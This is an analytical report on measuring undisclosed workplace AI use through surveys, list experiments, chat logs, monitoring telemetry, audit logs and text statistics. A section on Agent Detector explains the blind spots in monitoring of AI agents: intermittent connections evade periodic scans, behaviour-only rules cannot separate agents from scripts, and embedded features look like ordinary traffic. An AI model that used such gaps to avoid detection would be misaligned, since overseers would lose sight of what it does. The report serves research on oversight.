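| PagerDuty | Office professionals who had used AI for work, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in four countries | Having used AI tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% | PagerDuty |

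The figures differ partly because the surveys calculate their percentages from different groups. PagerDuty's 66% is a share of respondents who have used AI for work, while BlackFog's 49% is a share of all respondents.

The mix of senior and junior staff can matter even more. At TrustedTech's rates, a sample with 20% decision-makers would show 38% using shadow AI, and a sample with 80% would show 58%. Two polling companies could therefore report figures 20 points apart for the same workforce if they recruited different proportions of decision-makers.

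The time frame has a similar effect. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports from a single survey that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week. PagerDuty's 66% also includes anyone who has ever done it, even an employee who tried a forbidden chatbot only once, in 2023.

Survey wording can raise the figure further. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 on the polling platform Pollfish had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work. But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Employees whose employer supplies no tools have to find their own, and may have permission to do so.

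Many workers do not know whether the AI tools they use are approved. In TrustedTech's survey, 14% used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews with 65 staff at a single software company. Of these, 41 said they knew of no AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unsure of the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. The form had no option for someone who knew the policy and broke it, and the interviewer was a fellow employee, so "not aware of any policy" may have been a convenient answer for some. Even so, if confusion is nearly this common, a question about "unauthorized" AI partly measures what people believe about the rules.

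Sponsors have something to gain from alarming results. BlackFog sells cybersecurity products that are meant to stop unauthorized data transfers, including those to AI tools. Microsoft sells AI assistants for the workplace and, as Balakrishnan reports, released tools in May 2026 to help companies detect shadow AI. The others in the table are not mainly security companies, though Thomson Reuters sells AI products to the professions it surveyed and PagerDuty (2026) advertises "AI-first operations management". A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, by choosing the definition and sample. However, BlackFog's 49% is well below PagerDuty's 66%, so a motive to sell security software does not explain the order of the results. Differences in base, time frame and wording explain more of it.

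### When the manager knows

Managers often know about unapproved AI use. In August 2025, Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, surveyed 1,003 employed US adults. MarketingProfs reports that 59% did work with AI tools that their employer had not approved. Among these users, 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it, and another 16% said their manager did not care.

About a third of all respondents (57% of the 59% who used unapproved tools) therefore believed their manager supported this use. Only 27% of the users, or 16% of all respondents, could have been hiding their use from a manager, and some of those may have had a manager who knew and objected. The survey recorded only what employees believed about their managers, who might describe things differently.

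It is debatable whether a tool that a manager supports is "unapproved". In a company where only the IT department can approve software, a manager's encouragement does not make a tool approved, and confidential data may still go to a vendor that has no contract with the company. But the manager's support matters considerably for the quality of the work, because a manager who knows that a chatbot drafted a report can check it with that in mind.

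What counts as approval is even less clear among senior staff, because some executives could presumably have approved the tools they used. According to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*, 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. PagerDuty found that 81% of office professionals thought their company had different AI rules for its leaders, or applied the rules to them differently. An employee who sees a director using a forbidden chatbot may reasonably conclude that nobody takes the ban seriously.

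### Reasons for hiding AI use

PagerDuty asked people who use AI for work why they would hide it. One of the most common reasons was to avoid scrutiny from managers or leaders (33%). Others were restrictive policies, judgment from coworkers, and uncertainty about whether the use was allowed (29%). Another 29% said they would not hide it. Thirty-nine percent said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than ask permission and risk being refused.

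Fear of judgment is also prominent in the most detailed study of the subject, *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 180 users of AI chatbots. Of these, 112 said they had kept some use secret. They described 125 cases, about 15% of which involved tasks at work. The researchers sorted the reasons for secrecy into how people viewed their own use and how they thought others would view it. In an earlier study that they cite, a non-native English speaker who used ChatGPT to revise emails worried that her professors would think differently of her if they knew.

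In an experiment with 300 users, Zhang and colleagues separated passive non-disclosure, in which people do not mention AI but would admit using it if asked, from active concealment, in which they would hide it even if asked. For a general information search, 40% intended not to mention the AI and 16% intended to conceal it. For five other kinds of task, including work tasks and creative writing, the figures were 72% and 54%. How harshly people expected others to judge them explained most of the difference between tasks, and the researchers found no significant effect of demographics or personality.

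These percentages measure intentions in imagined situations, so they may not match what people do. The distinction between passive non-disclosure and active concealment still helps in interpreting surveys. A passive non-discloser can answer an anonymous questionnaire truthfully and be counted among those who "avoided revealing" AI use. An active concealer may also lie to the researcher, so direct questions probably miss the most determined concealers. Experiments on disclosure address the separate question of whether colleagues judge AI users harshly.

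TrustedTech found that decision-makers were more likely than other employees to think their organization monitored AI use. Help Net Security suggests that some decision-makers may avoid approved platforms because they do not want a record of AI use attached to their name. If so, monitoring the approved platforms could lead some of them to use AI where their employer cannot see it.

### Asking about other people

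One way to correct for dishonest answers is to ask people about their peers. A student who is embarrassed about using AI has little to lose by saying that her classmates use it. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried this with 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. *Underreporting of AI use* reports that about 60% of the students said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says that students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while their median answer for other people was four to five days.

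The University of Chicago explains in its account of the study that the two averages should agree because respondents and their peers belong to the same population. If they do not, at least one must be wrong. The researchers asked a separate group of students why the gap existed, and most cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Imas concludes that true use is much closer to 90% than to 60%, though he says nobody can be sure without seeing what students do on their computers.

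The rival explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that students constantly hear talk about ChatGPT and see it open on other people's laptops. One respondent thought that only a small group really relied on AI for coursework, but that this group was so visible that everyone else thought its use was typical. Research on alcohol and drugs has often found the same error, with students overestimating how much their classmates drink.

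The follow-up survey does not show which of these explanations is right. It had 98 respondents, who gave opinions about other students' motives. A student who wrongly believes that everybody uses AI will assume that those who deny it are lying.

The phrasing of the peer question may also inflate the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If that was the question, the 90% and the 60% measure different things. On a campus where 60% of students use AI, the typical student is a user, so every student could truthfully answer yes. The gap in days per week is better evidence because both figures measure the same thing, but it too could arise because students overestimate how often others use AI.

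Several people can report the same person's misuse when they are asked about colleagues' behavior. In the 47-country study, 47% of AI users said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. The gap does not imply that people were hiding their own misuse. If one member of a ten-person team pastes a contract into a chatbot and everybody hears about it, nine people can report a colleague's misuse even though only one person misused AI.

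Employees may also overreport their AI use. Imas points out that where an employer encourages AI, staff who do not use it may exaggerate. An executive who has spent a year urging staff to adopt AI has a reason to overstate their own use, and this may inflate some of the very high figures for senior managers. Asking people about their peers' use could help detect this too, because the answers would give a lower figure than self-reports if people were exaggerating their own use.

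### The list experiment

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. The estimate is then:

Share with the sensitive behavior = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it

Suppose a company randomly splits 2,000 employees into two groups of 1,000 and asks each employee how many statements on a list are true of them. The comparison group gets three harmless statements, such as "I traveled for work last month", and its answers average 1.40. The other group gets the same three plus "I have used AI on a report without telling my manager", and its answers average 1.62. Because the split was random, the three harmless statements should contribute about 1.40 to the second average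 too. The other 0.22 comes from the statement about AI, so an estimated 22% of employees have used AI this way.

An employee who answers "two" does not reveal whether the sensitive statement is true, since any two of the four might be the true ones. Answering "four" does reveal that it is true, so researchers try to include one harmless statement that is true of few people. They also include one that is true of most people, so that few respondents have only the sensitive statement to count.

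A list experiment needs many more respondents than a direct question to reach the same precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, that methods meant to reduce the bias can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. Writing about a related technique that uses chance to hide individual answers, Imas adds that privacy is less useful when people do not want to admit something to themselves.

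List experiments can give very different results from direct questions when the behavior is clearly shameful. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that cheating with AI was almost three times as common as students admitted when asked directly.

### Comparing surveys with chat logs

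*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) compared both kinds of question with records of what people had done. It studied workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A researcher who pays for a person's opinion usually wants it to come from that person, so AI use on Prolific resembles undisclosed AI use by a contractor.

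In July 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They randomly assigned 504 of them to answer directly whether they had ever used "ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study". The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment. Each saw two lists of three harmless statements, with the AI statement added to one list at random, and the researchers averaged the two resulting estimates.

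When asked directly, 11.3% of respondents said they had used AI on a study (uncertainty range 8.7% to 14.3%). The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%), which was not significantly different. The list estimate is less precise, although it is based on four times as many people. A standard test found no sign that adding the AI statement had changed people's answers to the harmless ones.

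The contrast with Nguyen and Goto may arise because Nguyen and Goto asked about cheating, whereas Sehgal and colleagues asked about any AI help, whether or not the study allowed it. Participants in the latter study may have felt little shame about admitting AI use, leaving little for the list experiment to remove.

The chat logs came from a different sample. In an earlier project, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers then asked them for their Prolific records, and 408 supplied usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent between the start and end of each submission, then used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had answered or materially contributed to any part of the task.

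By this measure, 68.4% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. But only 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total, involved ChatGPT, and that share did not detectably rise over more than three years.

The 68.4% from the logs is far above the survey's 11.3% and 14.2%, but the figures describe different people, so the gap alone does not show that most users lied in the survey. Everyone in the log sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% in a follow-up with 500 of the survey respondents. Still, this difference seems too small to explain the gap. If 68.4% of the weekly users in the survey sample had used AI on a study, and none of the others had, the overall figure would be 43%, three times the list estimate.

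Dishonesty or forgetting could explain some of what remains. The 408 workers made an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT one question during one of them might not remember it. Others may not count looking up a word as help with a study. Mistakes by the AI model that classified the chats could also inflate the 68.4%, because a single wrong label is enough to count a worker as a user. In a check of 100 submissions, the model and a human annotator disagreed on 12. Asking the 408 donors the survey question and comparing each answer with that person's log would help separate these explanations.

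The 1% figure is more secure. Only 1.76% of the submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message, so the share for the recorded chats could not exceed 1.76% even if every overlapping message had been a request for help. The main gap in the evidence is that the logs do not cover other AI services, which 76.5% of the donors used more than once a month. But even if the workers had used those services for twice as many submissions as they used ChatGPT for, the total would be only about 3%.

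The researchers who paid for the work almost never penalized AI use, approving 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 61 confirmed cases, the study's instructions explicitly banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60 that reached a payment decision. Prolific offers a detector for AI-written text, but it covers only open-ended answers, and more than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers.

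### Shares of people and shares of work

The 68.4% and the 1% come from the same logs. The first is the share of workers who used ChatGPT on a study at least once, and the second is the share of submissions that were assisted. The top 5% of workers, 21 people, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 258 or so who had used ChatGPT on a study averaged about ten each. Without the top 21, the share of assisted submissions would fall from 1% to 0.4%.

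Most workplace surveys report only the share of people who use AI, not how often they use it. PagerDuty's 66% could describe an office where two-thirds of the staff tried a forbidden chatbot once, or one where they use it for everything they write. Suppose an office has 100 people who each produce 500 documents a year. If 66 of them each used the chatbot for one document, it would affect 66 documents out of 50,000, or about 0.1%. If they used it for every document, it would affect 66%.

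The 1% figure should not be applied to offices. Prolific tasks are short, many need only a few clicks, and workers often have good reason to think that AI is unwelcome. An employee who writes reports all day and has a company-paid AI assistant may use it on most of them. But surveys in any workplace should measure the share of people who use AI separately from the share of work that involves it. They can do this fairly easily by asking how many of a respondent's last ten documents involved AI.

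Whether the share of people or the share of work is more useful depends on the risk. An employer worried about leaks needs to know how many people use AI, because one upload of a customer database can do lasting damage. An auditor who wants to know how many letters to the public contain AI-written text needs the share of work. If use is as concentrated in offices as it is on Prolific, a few heavy users would account for much of it, and a survey that counts everybody once would not reveal them.

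### What indirect questions cannot reach

List experiments and peer questions deal with reluctance to answer, but they work only if somebody knows the answer. In a list experiment, a receptionist who thinks her email program's autocomplete is a fixed list of phrases would leave "I used AI to write to a customer" out of her count because she believes it is false. The difference between the two group averages would not reflect her AI use, regardless of the sample size or privacy protections.

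Questions about colleagues' AI use might occasionally work better, because a colleague may recognize an AI feature that the user does not. But colleagues often share the same software and the same assumptions about it, and they are more likely to notice an open chatbot than a few gray words of suggested text at the end of a sentence.

Unlike a list experiment, prompting people with examples of AI features helps them recognize their own AI use but does not reduce their shame about it. A researcher could address both problems by including a concrete description in a list experiment, such as "Last week I sent an email containing a sentence that the program had suggested." The receptionist could count that statement correctly without knowing that AI was involved, and a colleague who did know could count it without admitting to AI use.

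## What monitoring software can and cannot see

Software can record AI use without a survey, including use that the worker does not recognize as AI. For example, the company that runs an email program's autocomplete can log every request that a receptionist's computer sends. Employers can collect telemetry from their networks, computers, browsers and software vendors, and can check account permissions and payments. Each source records an event, such as a connection or a purchase, from which an analyst infers that a person used AI. The inference can be wrong because some AI use leaves no record and some events occur when nobody is using AI.

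### Network traffic

When an employee opens a chatbot, the computer looks up the service's address and connects to it. Many companies route their traffic through a gateway that logs these connections and compares each address with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*), and Microsoft's product cannot discover an application that is missing from it. The gateway counts the connections, or the people and devices that made them.

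That count omits employees' phones on mobile networks and laptops used at home without the gateway's software. It also omits models that run entirely on the user's computer, since they send nothing out. A connection does not show which program opened it, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if they call the same AI service. The log can also overcount, because someone who follows a link to a chatbot and closes the page has connected to an AI service without using it.

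### The blind spot for embedded features

Suppose an employee reading a long email thread clicks the summary button. The email program already fetches messages and saves drafts over an encrypted connection to its vendor. The summary request and the reply can use the same connection and the same address. In the employer's network log, the activity then looks like ordinary email traffic, whether or not the employee used AI.

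Some vendors may send AI requests to a separate address, which a catalog can list. But an employer cannot assume that a vendor does this, so a network log that shows no AI traffic is very weak evidence that nobody used an embedded feature.

Researchers can sometimes learn a lot about encrypted traffic from the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite a study that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses this way and inferred the topic of 53%. The technique might help tell a summary from an ordinary email, but it requires training on each provider's traffic and yields only a probability. It also comes uncomfortably close to reading what people wrote.

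Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, which covers a report by the security company Netskope, lists AI features embedded in everyday office tools as a remaining problem because many security programs cannot detect them. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, also treat embedded features as a distinct risk. They interviewed 32 managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations, arguing that logs, surveys and incident data alone cannot show shadow AI adequately. Only one organization reported seeing no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. Some managers estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used shadow AI, but those estimates are guesses, and managers can describe only the use that somebody has noticed.

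### What the office suites log

The vendor of an office suite runs or arranges the AI built into it, so the suite's administrator logs can show much of the AI use that monitoring software misses. Microsoft keeps an audit log for security and legal purposes, and separate usage reports for managers who want to know whether staff are adopting Copilot.

According to Microsoft, the audit log records who used Copilot, when, in which program, and which files it drew on. The log covers embedded drafting, because it distinguishes help in a side panel from text that Copilot writes directly into a Word document or an email draft. It stores an identifying number for each prompt and response, but not the wording. Early versions of the log left out Outlook, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting Audit Events for Copilot for Microsoft 365*. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) also describes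 a flaw, since fixed, that kept some file names out of the records.

The usage report counts "active users", whom Microsoft defines as people who perform an intentional action. Opening the Copilot panel in Word does not count, but submitting a prompt does, as does clicking "Summarize" on an Outlook thread or asking for a draft. The definition is broad enough to include opening the AI notes after a Teams meeting and, since December 2025, viewing a page of AI-generated meeting notes in Loop, Microsoft's shared workspace. The total therefore includes both people who only read AI-written notes and people who asked a model to write something.

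Microsoft's list of counted features in Outlook covers summaries, drafts, coaching and chat, but not the words Outlook suggests as someone types. Another Microsoft product, Copilot Analytics, did not count suggested replies, translation or coaching until June 2026, when the company began adding them (Microsoft, 2026). Employees without a Copilot license appear in a separate report on Copilot Chat, which leaves out the editing mode in Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft also warns that totals built from the audit log may not match the usage reports.

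Google's log covers more automatic features. *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists the actions that Google records when its Gemini models run in its office suite, Workspace, including suggested replies, text completion, inline proofreading and "proactive" summaries. An administrator can look up the email address, program and device behind an action, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*. The log could therefore identify a receptionist who has never recognized her autocomplete as AI.

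Google classes these events as "active" or "inactive", depending on whether it considers the user to be actively engaging with Gemini. Only active events count toward active use, which makes sense for a company that wants to see whether staff find the product useful. But this excludes events that matter for oversight, since much of the unrecognized use is probably classed as inactive. A report would serve oversight better if it gave both figures.

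Even the full log does not show whether anyone relied on a suggestion. Google documents fields for the action, the program, the category and the place in the interface where the interaction began, but none for whether the user accepted the text. A log may therefore contain hundreds of suggested replies that nobody sent.

Administrators also have trouble interpreting these records. In *Which action fields should be excluded when measuring human actions*, a 2026 thread on a Google forum, one administrator asks how to remove background events and double counting. Another recommends filtering by category, but suspects that two of the events classed as active appear automatically when somebody opens Gemini. Both think that editing one image can produce two entries. A figure can also rise because a definition changed, as with the Census Bureau's question. Google reclassified some summaries in its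 Chat program as active, and the notice reproduced in thenote.app's *View Google Chat usage metrics in Gemini reports dashboard* tells administrators to expect shifts in their user counts.

### Programs on the computer

An inventory of installed software shows which computers have an AI program, but not whether anyone opens it. It also misses AI features embedded in programs it already lists, as well as short scripts that have no installer.

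Canale and Soulis studied the harder problem of finding unapproved *agents* on Windows computers. An agent here is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, and software carries them out. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, has a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for the online addresses of AI services. It checks whether a program is connected to one of these services and also runs commands, then combines this with evidence from installed software, settings and usage history.

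The catalog is necessary, they argue, because behavior alone cannot identify an agent. They describe a running program by two sets of features, its behavior β (such as the commands it runs and the timing of its connections) and the identities ι of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioral twins" if β is the same and ι differs. For any detection rule f that uses only behavior:

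If β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b)

If a monitoring rule cannot distinguish an agent from an ordinary script that contacts a software library, it must flag both or neither, so it will either raise a false alarm or miss the agent. The argument is sound but narrow, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. In practice, agents and scripts may differ in the timing of their traffic, and a more sophisticated rule could use that difference.

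The test used one laptop, 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads that involved no AI service. The synthetic agents contacted AI services with invalid keys, so no model answered, and ran harmless commands at intervals. The full test ran five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

With ordinary rights, two simple behavior-only rules were tested. One found nine of the 12 agents and the other found ten, but each also flagged four of the nine ordinary workloads. Three of those four were twins that the researchers had built for the purpose, and the fourth was a routine software package installation, so four in nine is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in an ordinary office. The false alarm on the package installation is more worrying, because developers install packages all the time.

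Agent Detector flagged none of the nine and found all 12 agents in most runs, or 11 of 12 with administrator rights. The researchers acknowledge that these results overstate the program's accuracy, because they had corrected it after seeing its earlier mistakes on the same tests and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent, when the evidence was freshest.

In a separate experiment that is more informative about real use, the researchers ran an agent that contacted its AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned the computer 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had an open connection during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, uncertainty range 23% to 54%). A scan records only one moment, so it finds an intermittent agent roughly as often as the agent is connected.

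The size of this error depends on how long the agent runs. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. If an agent like this one ran for eight hours, and each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding it, the scans would have about a 98% chance of detecting it at least once. An agent that ran for only seven minutes would have about a 12% chance of running during a scan, and its overall chance of being detected would be about 4%. Hourly scans would therefore count nearly all the heavy users of such agents but very few of the occasional ones. Commercial tools are easier to count because they leave installation records and usage history.

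Hourly scans would also skew comparisons between AI providers, probably by overstating Anthropic's share. Anthropic publishes a range of internet addresses that only its AI service uses, so Agent Detector can recognize a connection to it at any time. Several other providers, including OpenAI, share addresses with unrelated websites. For those, the program relies on Windows's temporary record of recently visited domain names, whose entries expired within one to five minutes in the tests.

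A count of active AI software can also exceed the number of people using it. On the researcher's own computer, Agent Detector listed as active two background services that run whether or not anyone uses the AI applications they belong to.

Embedded features in office software are even harder to detect. A word processor uses the same program to save a document and to request an AI rewrite, and it may contact the same vendor address for both. Both β and ι can then match, so adding names to the catalog does not help. Canale and Soulis did not test this situation, and Agent Detector by design ignores web browser connections, through which many people now use their office suite.

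### Browsers, permissions and payments

Monitoring inside the browser avoids some of these problems because the browser decrypts the page before displaying it. An extension can record that an employee opened a chatbot, whether they signed in with a company or personal account, and what they pasted. It could also record a click on a summary button in web-based email, if the extension's maker has written a rule for that button. It misses AI use in desktop programs and on phones. Microsoft's audit log can include use of other companies' AI applications that browser or network controls detect, but the customer has to turn those records on and pay extra for them.

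Account permissions reveal AI applications that connect to company data. If an employee links an AI note-taker to a work calendar, the system has to grant the application access, and Microsoft lists such grants among the events in its audit log. The log counts permissions, which may have little to do with how much people use the applications. One administrator can approve an application for a thousand people who never open it. Pasting a contract into a chatbot requires no permission, and AI features built into the office suite generally use the access the suite already has.

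A firm's spending records count licenses and expense claims. Like the Ramp index, they omit free tools and embedded features and include unused subscriptions.

### The AI provider's own logs

The company that runs the model can log every request, including those from phones and embedded features. Prolific workers donated chat histories from such logs to researchers, and these histories showed use that no employer could have counted.

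Providers count accounts, and one person may have two. An account opened with a personal email address may not show where its owner works. When a software company builds its summary button on another company's model, the model's provider knows that the software company sent a request, but only the software company can connect that request to an employee. An employer gets only the data its vendors choose to share, unless a contract or a legal duty requires more.

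### Reports from security vendors

Security companies publish statistics from their customers' telemetry. Unlike surveys, these statistics record what people did on monitored systems, so they do not depend on memory or honesty. But the companies choose what to count, and they have the same commercial interest as some sponsors of shadow AI surveys.

The main finding of Netskope's widely quoted *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) is that 47% of people who use generative AI at work do so through personal accounts. The data come from customers' cloud traffic between October 2024 and October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).

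Netskope's 47% figure is the share of detected AI users who use personal accounts, so it doesn't measure how many employees use AI. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* specifies that people use these accounts "either exclusively or alongside" company accounts. The 47% could therefore include an employee who writes all her reports with the company's assistant and once asks a personal chatbot for a recipe. TechCentral.ie describes the personal accounts as ones that companies are not overseeing, but Netskope was able to count them in its customers' traffic.

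Netskope also reports that the average organization has 223 incidents a month in which users send sensitive data to AI applications, and that the figure reaches 2,100 in the top quarter. If the top quarter averages at least 2,100, the mean for all organizations must be at least 525, so the 223 is probably a median. An incident is a violation of a data policy, so an organization that adopts stricter rules can record more incidents even if its employees' behavior doesn't change.

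Netskope sells the controls that detect and block such transfers, which helps explain why its report counts violations and not harmless uses. Its customers are organizations that bought cloud security. They may have more sensitive data to protect than other organizations, but their staff may also be more careful because they know their employer monitors them. The 47% is good evidence that personal accounts are common at such organizations, but it is a poor basis for estimating the rate elsewhere.

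Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* covers personal accounts, unapproved applications and browser extensions. It draws on analysis by LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai has acquired and whose product it advertises alongside the findings. One finding is that a small group of "AI power users" has emerged. This fits the concentration of use on Prolific, but a company that sells monitoring benefits from the idea that a few risky individuals need watching.

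Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's claim that security programs detect only about a third of their organization's real AI footprint. This claim is harder to accept. The vendor studied customers of its own discovery product, who presumably bought it because they suspected they were missing something. The "real" footprint can also include only what some tool could find.

### An invented firm of 1,000 people

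In an invented firm of 1,000 employees, 420 use a public chatbot on their work computers in one month, and 250 of these also use the office suite's AI assistant. Another 60 use only the assistant, and 50 use the chatbot only on their own phones. A further 130 use AI only by accepting suggested phrases in email, which they do not recognize as AI. The firm therefore has 660 AI users, but that total does not appear in any of its data sources.

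| Source | What it counts | Number | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network log | People whose computers connected to the chatbot | 450 | Includes 30 who opened the page and typed nothing; omits phones and the office suite |
| Software inventory | Computers with the chatbot's desktop program | 200 | Includes 80 where nobody has opened it; omits use in the browser |
| Browser monitoring | People who typed into the chatbot's web page | 380 | Omits 40 who use only the desktop program |
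| Office suite's usage report | People who actively used the assistant | 310 | Omits accepted suggestions |
| Office suite's full log | People with any AI event, including automatic ones | 900 | Includes 460 who ignored every suggestion |
| Account permissions | People who connected an AI application to their work account | 70 | Omits use that needs no connection |
| Spending records | Paid licenses for the assistant | 400 | Includes 90 that nobody used; omits the free chatbot |
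| Chatbot provider's log | Accounts belonging to the firm's staff | 520 | Counts 50 people twice; the provider may not know where they work |

Adding the column gives 3,230 AI users in a firm of 1,000. The total exceeds the headcount because the same person can appear in most of the rows, and some rows count computers, licenses or accounts rather than people.

Even two sources that both count people cannot simply be added. The network log and the usage report together give 760. The firm has to subtract the people who appear in both:

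People in either source = 450 + 310 − 250 = 510

Removing the 30 who typed nothing leaves 480 actual users. The other 180 are the 50 who use only their phones and the 130 who accept suggestions. The full log includes the 130, but the firm cannot use it to distinguish them from the 460 who ignored every suggestion.

Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden population from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Here the standard formula gives 450 × 310 ÷ 250 = 558, still about 100 too low. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a person's chance of appearing on the other, and that everyone has some chance of appearing. Both assumptions fail here, because chatbot users are much more likely than their colleagues to use the assistant, and the 180 could not have appeared on either list.

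The subtraction depends on knowing that 250 people appear in both sources. With only the two totals, the firm could tell only that between 450 and 760 people appeared in at least one source. To narrow that range, it would have to match the two lists name by name.

### The privacy objection

Better counts therefore require more surveillance of individual workers. Microsoft hides names in its usage reports by default, which protects employees and prevents the matching, but administrators can choose to show the names. Google (2025) suggests using its logs to find heavy users of Gemini who could share their expertise, but a manager who disapproves of AI could use the same list to decide whom to discipline. Monitoring can also capture what people wrote. Netskope's software had to inspect uploads to count those containing sensitive data, and Microsoft states that its audit data can help employers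 collect Copilot interactions for legal purposes.

Workers type things into chatbots that they would not share with a manager, such as a question about sick leave or a draft complaint about a colleague. If they hide some of their AI use because they fear their employer will read it, monitoring will make the employer's figures on AI use less accurate.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for processing information about its staff. Canale and Soulis, who review the regulation, consider the usual basis to be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent rarely works, because an employee is seldom free to refuse. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when performing their official tasks. Employers must also inform staff and collect only what is necessary for the purpose. If the monitoring is likely to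 create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment.

French law also bars employers from collecting personal information through a device that staff have not been told about beforehand. Firms with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. Rules in other countries differ, and some are less strict.

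The usual reply to the privacy objection is that monitoring can record which AI tools people use without recording the content. Agent Detector, for example, does not read prompts, conversations or files, and it stores a service's name but not the full web address. It also shows users a notice listing what it found, whereas Microsoft's guidance for its comparable product says that "end users are not notified or affected".

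Leaving prompts out of the records is a good answer to the fear that an employer will read private questions, but it does not fully resolve the privacy objection. Canale and Soulis concede that hourly records of a named person's tools add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent. Limits on how long the employer keeps the records and who can search them matter as much as leaving out the prompts.

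In the West Midlands case, a record showing only that someone had used Copilot would still have been useful. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. If the staff member searched in October 2025 with a work account, on a version of Copilot that the log covers, the entry should still have existed on 6 January 2026, when the chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI. Somebody could have used that entry to correct him without reading any prompts. Investigators would have needed the text of Copilot's answer to establish that it had supplied the false West Ham match.

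## Estimating AI use from finished documents

If nobody logged AI use and the writer hasn't disclosed it, the finished document may be the only evidence of it. Language models use certain words unusually often, and some of these can remain in the text whether they came from a chatbot on a personal phone or an autocomplete feature that the writer mistakes for a fixed list of phrases.

Words such as "crucial" and "delve" prove very little about AI use in a single document, because people used them long before chatbots existed. Readers barely do better than chance at telling AI text from human text, according to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews. But when such words suddenly become more common across many thousands of documents after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI use is the obvious explanation.

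Most of this research covers scientific papers, which are public, numerous and easy to date. An employer could apply the same methods to its own letters or reports if it has enough of them, including some written before chatbots came into use.

### A mixture of human and AI writing

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They treated each collection of papers as a blend of human and AI-modified text:

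D(X) = (1 − α) × P(X) + α × Q(X)

X is a piece of text, which is one sentence in the main analysis. P(X) is its probability in human writing, Q(X) its probability in AI-modified writing, and D(X) its probability in the blended collection. The unknown is α, the share of sentences that AI has substantially modified.

To estimate α, the researchers collected samples of human and AI writing. They used papers from 2020 as the human text. For the AI text, they had a language model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines, so that the two samples covered the same subjects and differed mainly in style. They then counted how often each word appeared in each sample, which gave them P and Q for any sentence, and searched for the value of α that made the sentences in the new papers most probable.

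Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new collection. Because 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, the estimated share of AI sentences in the collection, α, is 25%. The real calculation uses the whole vocabulary and does not label individual sentences as AI.

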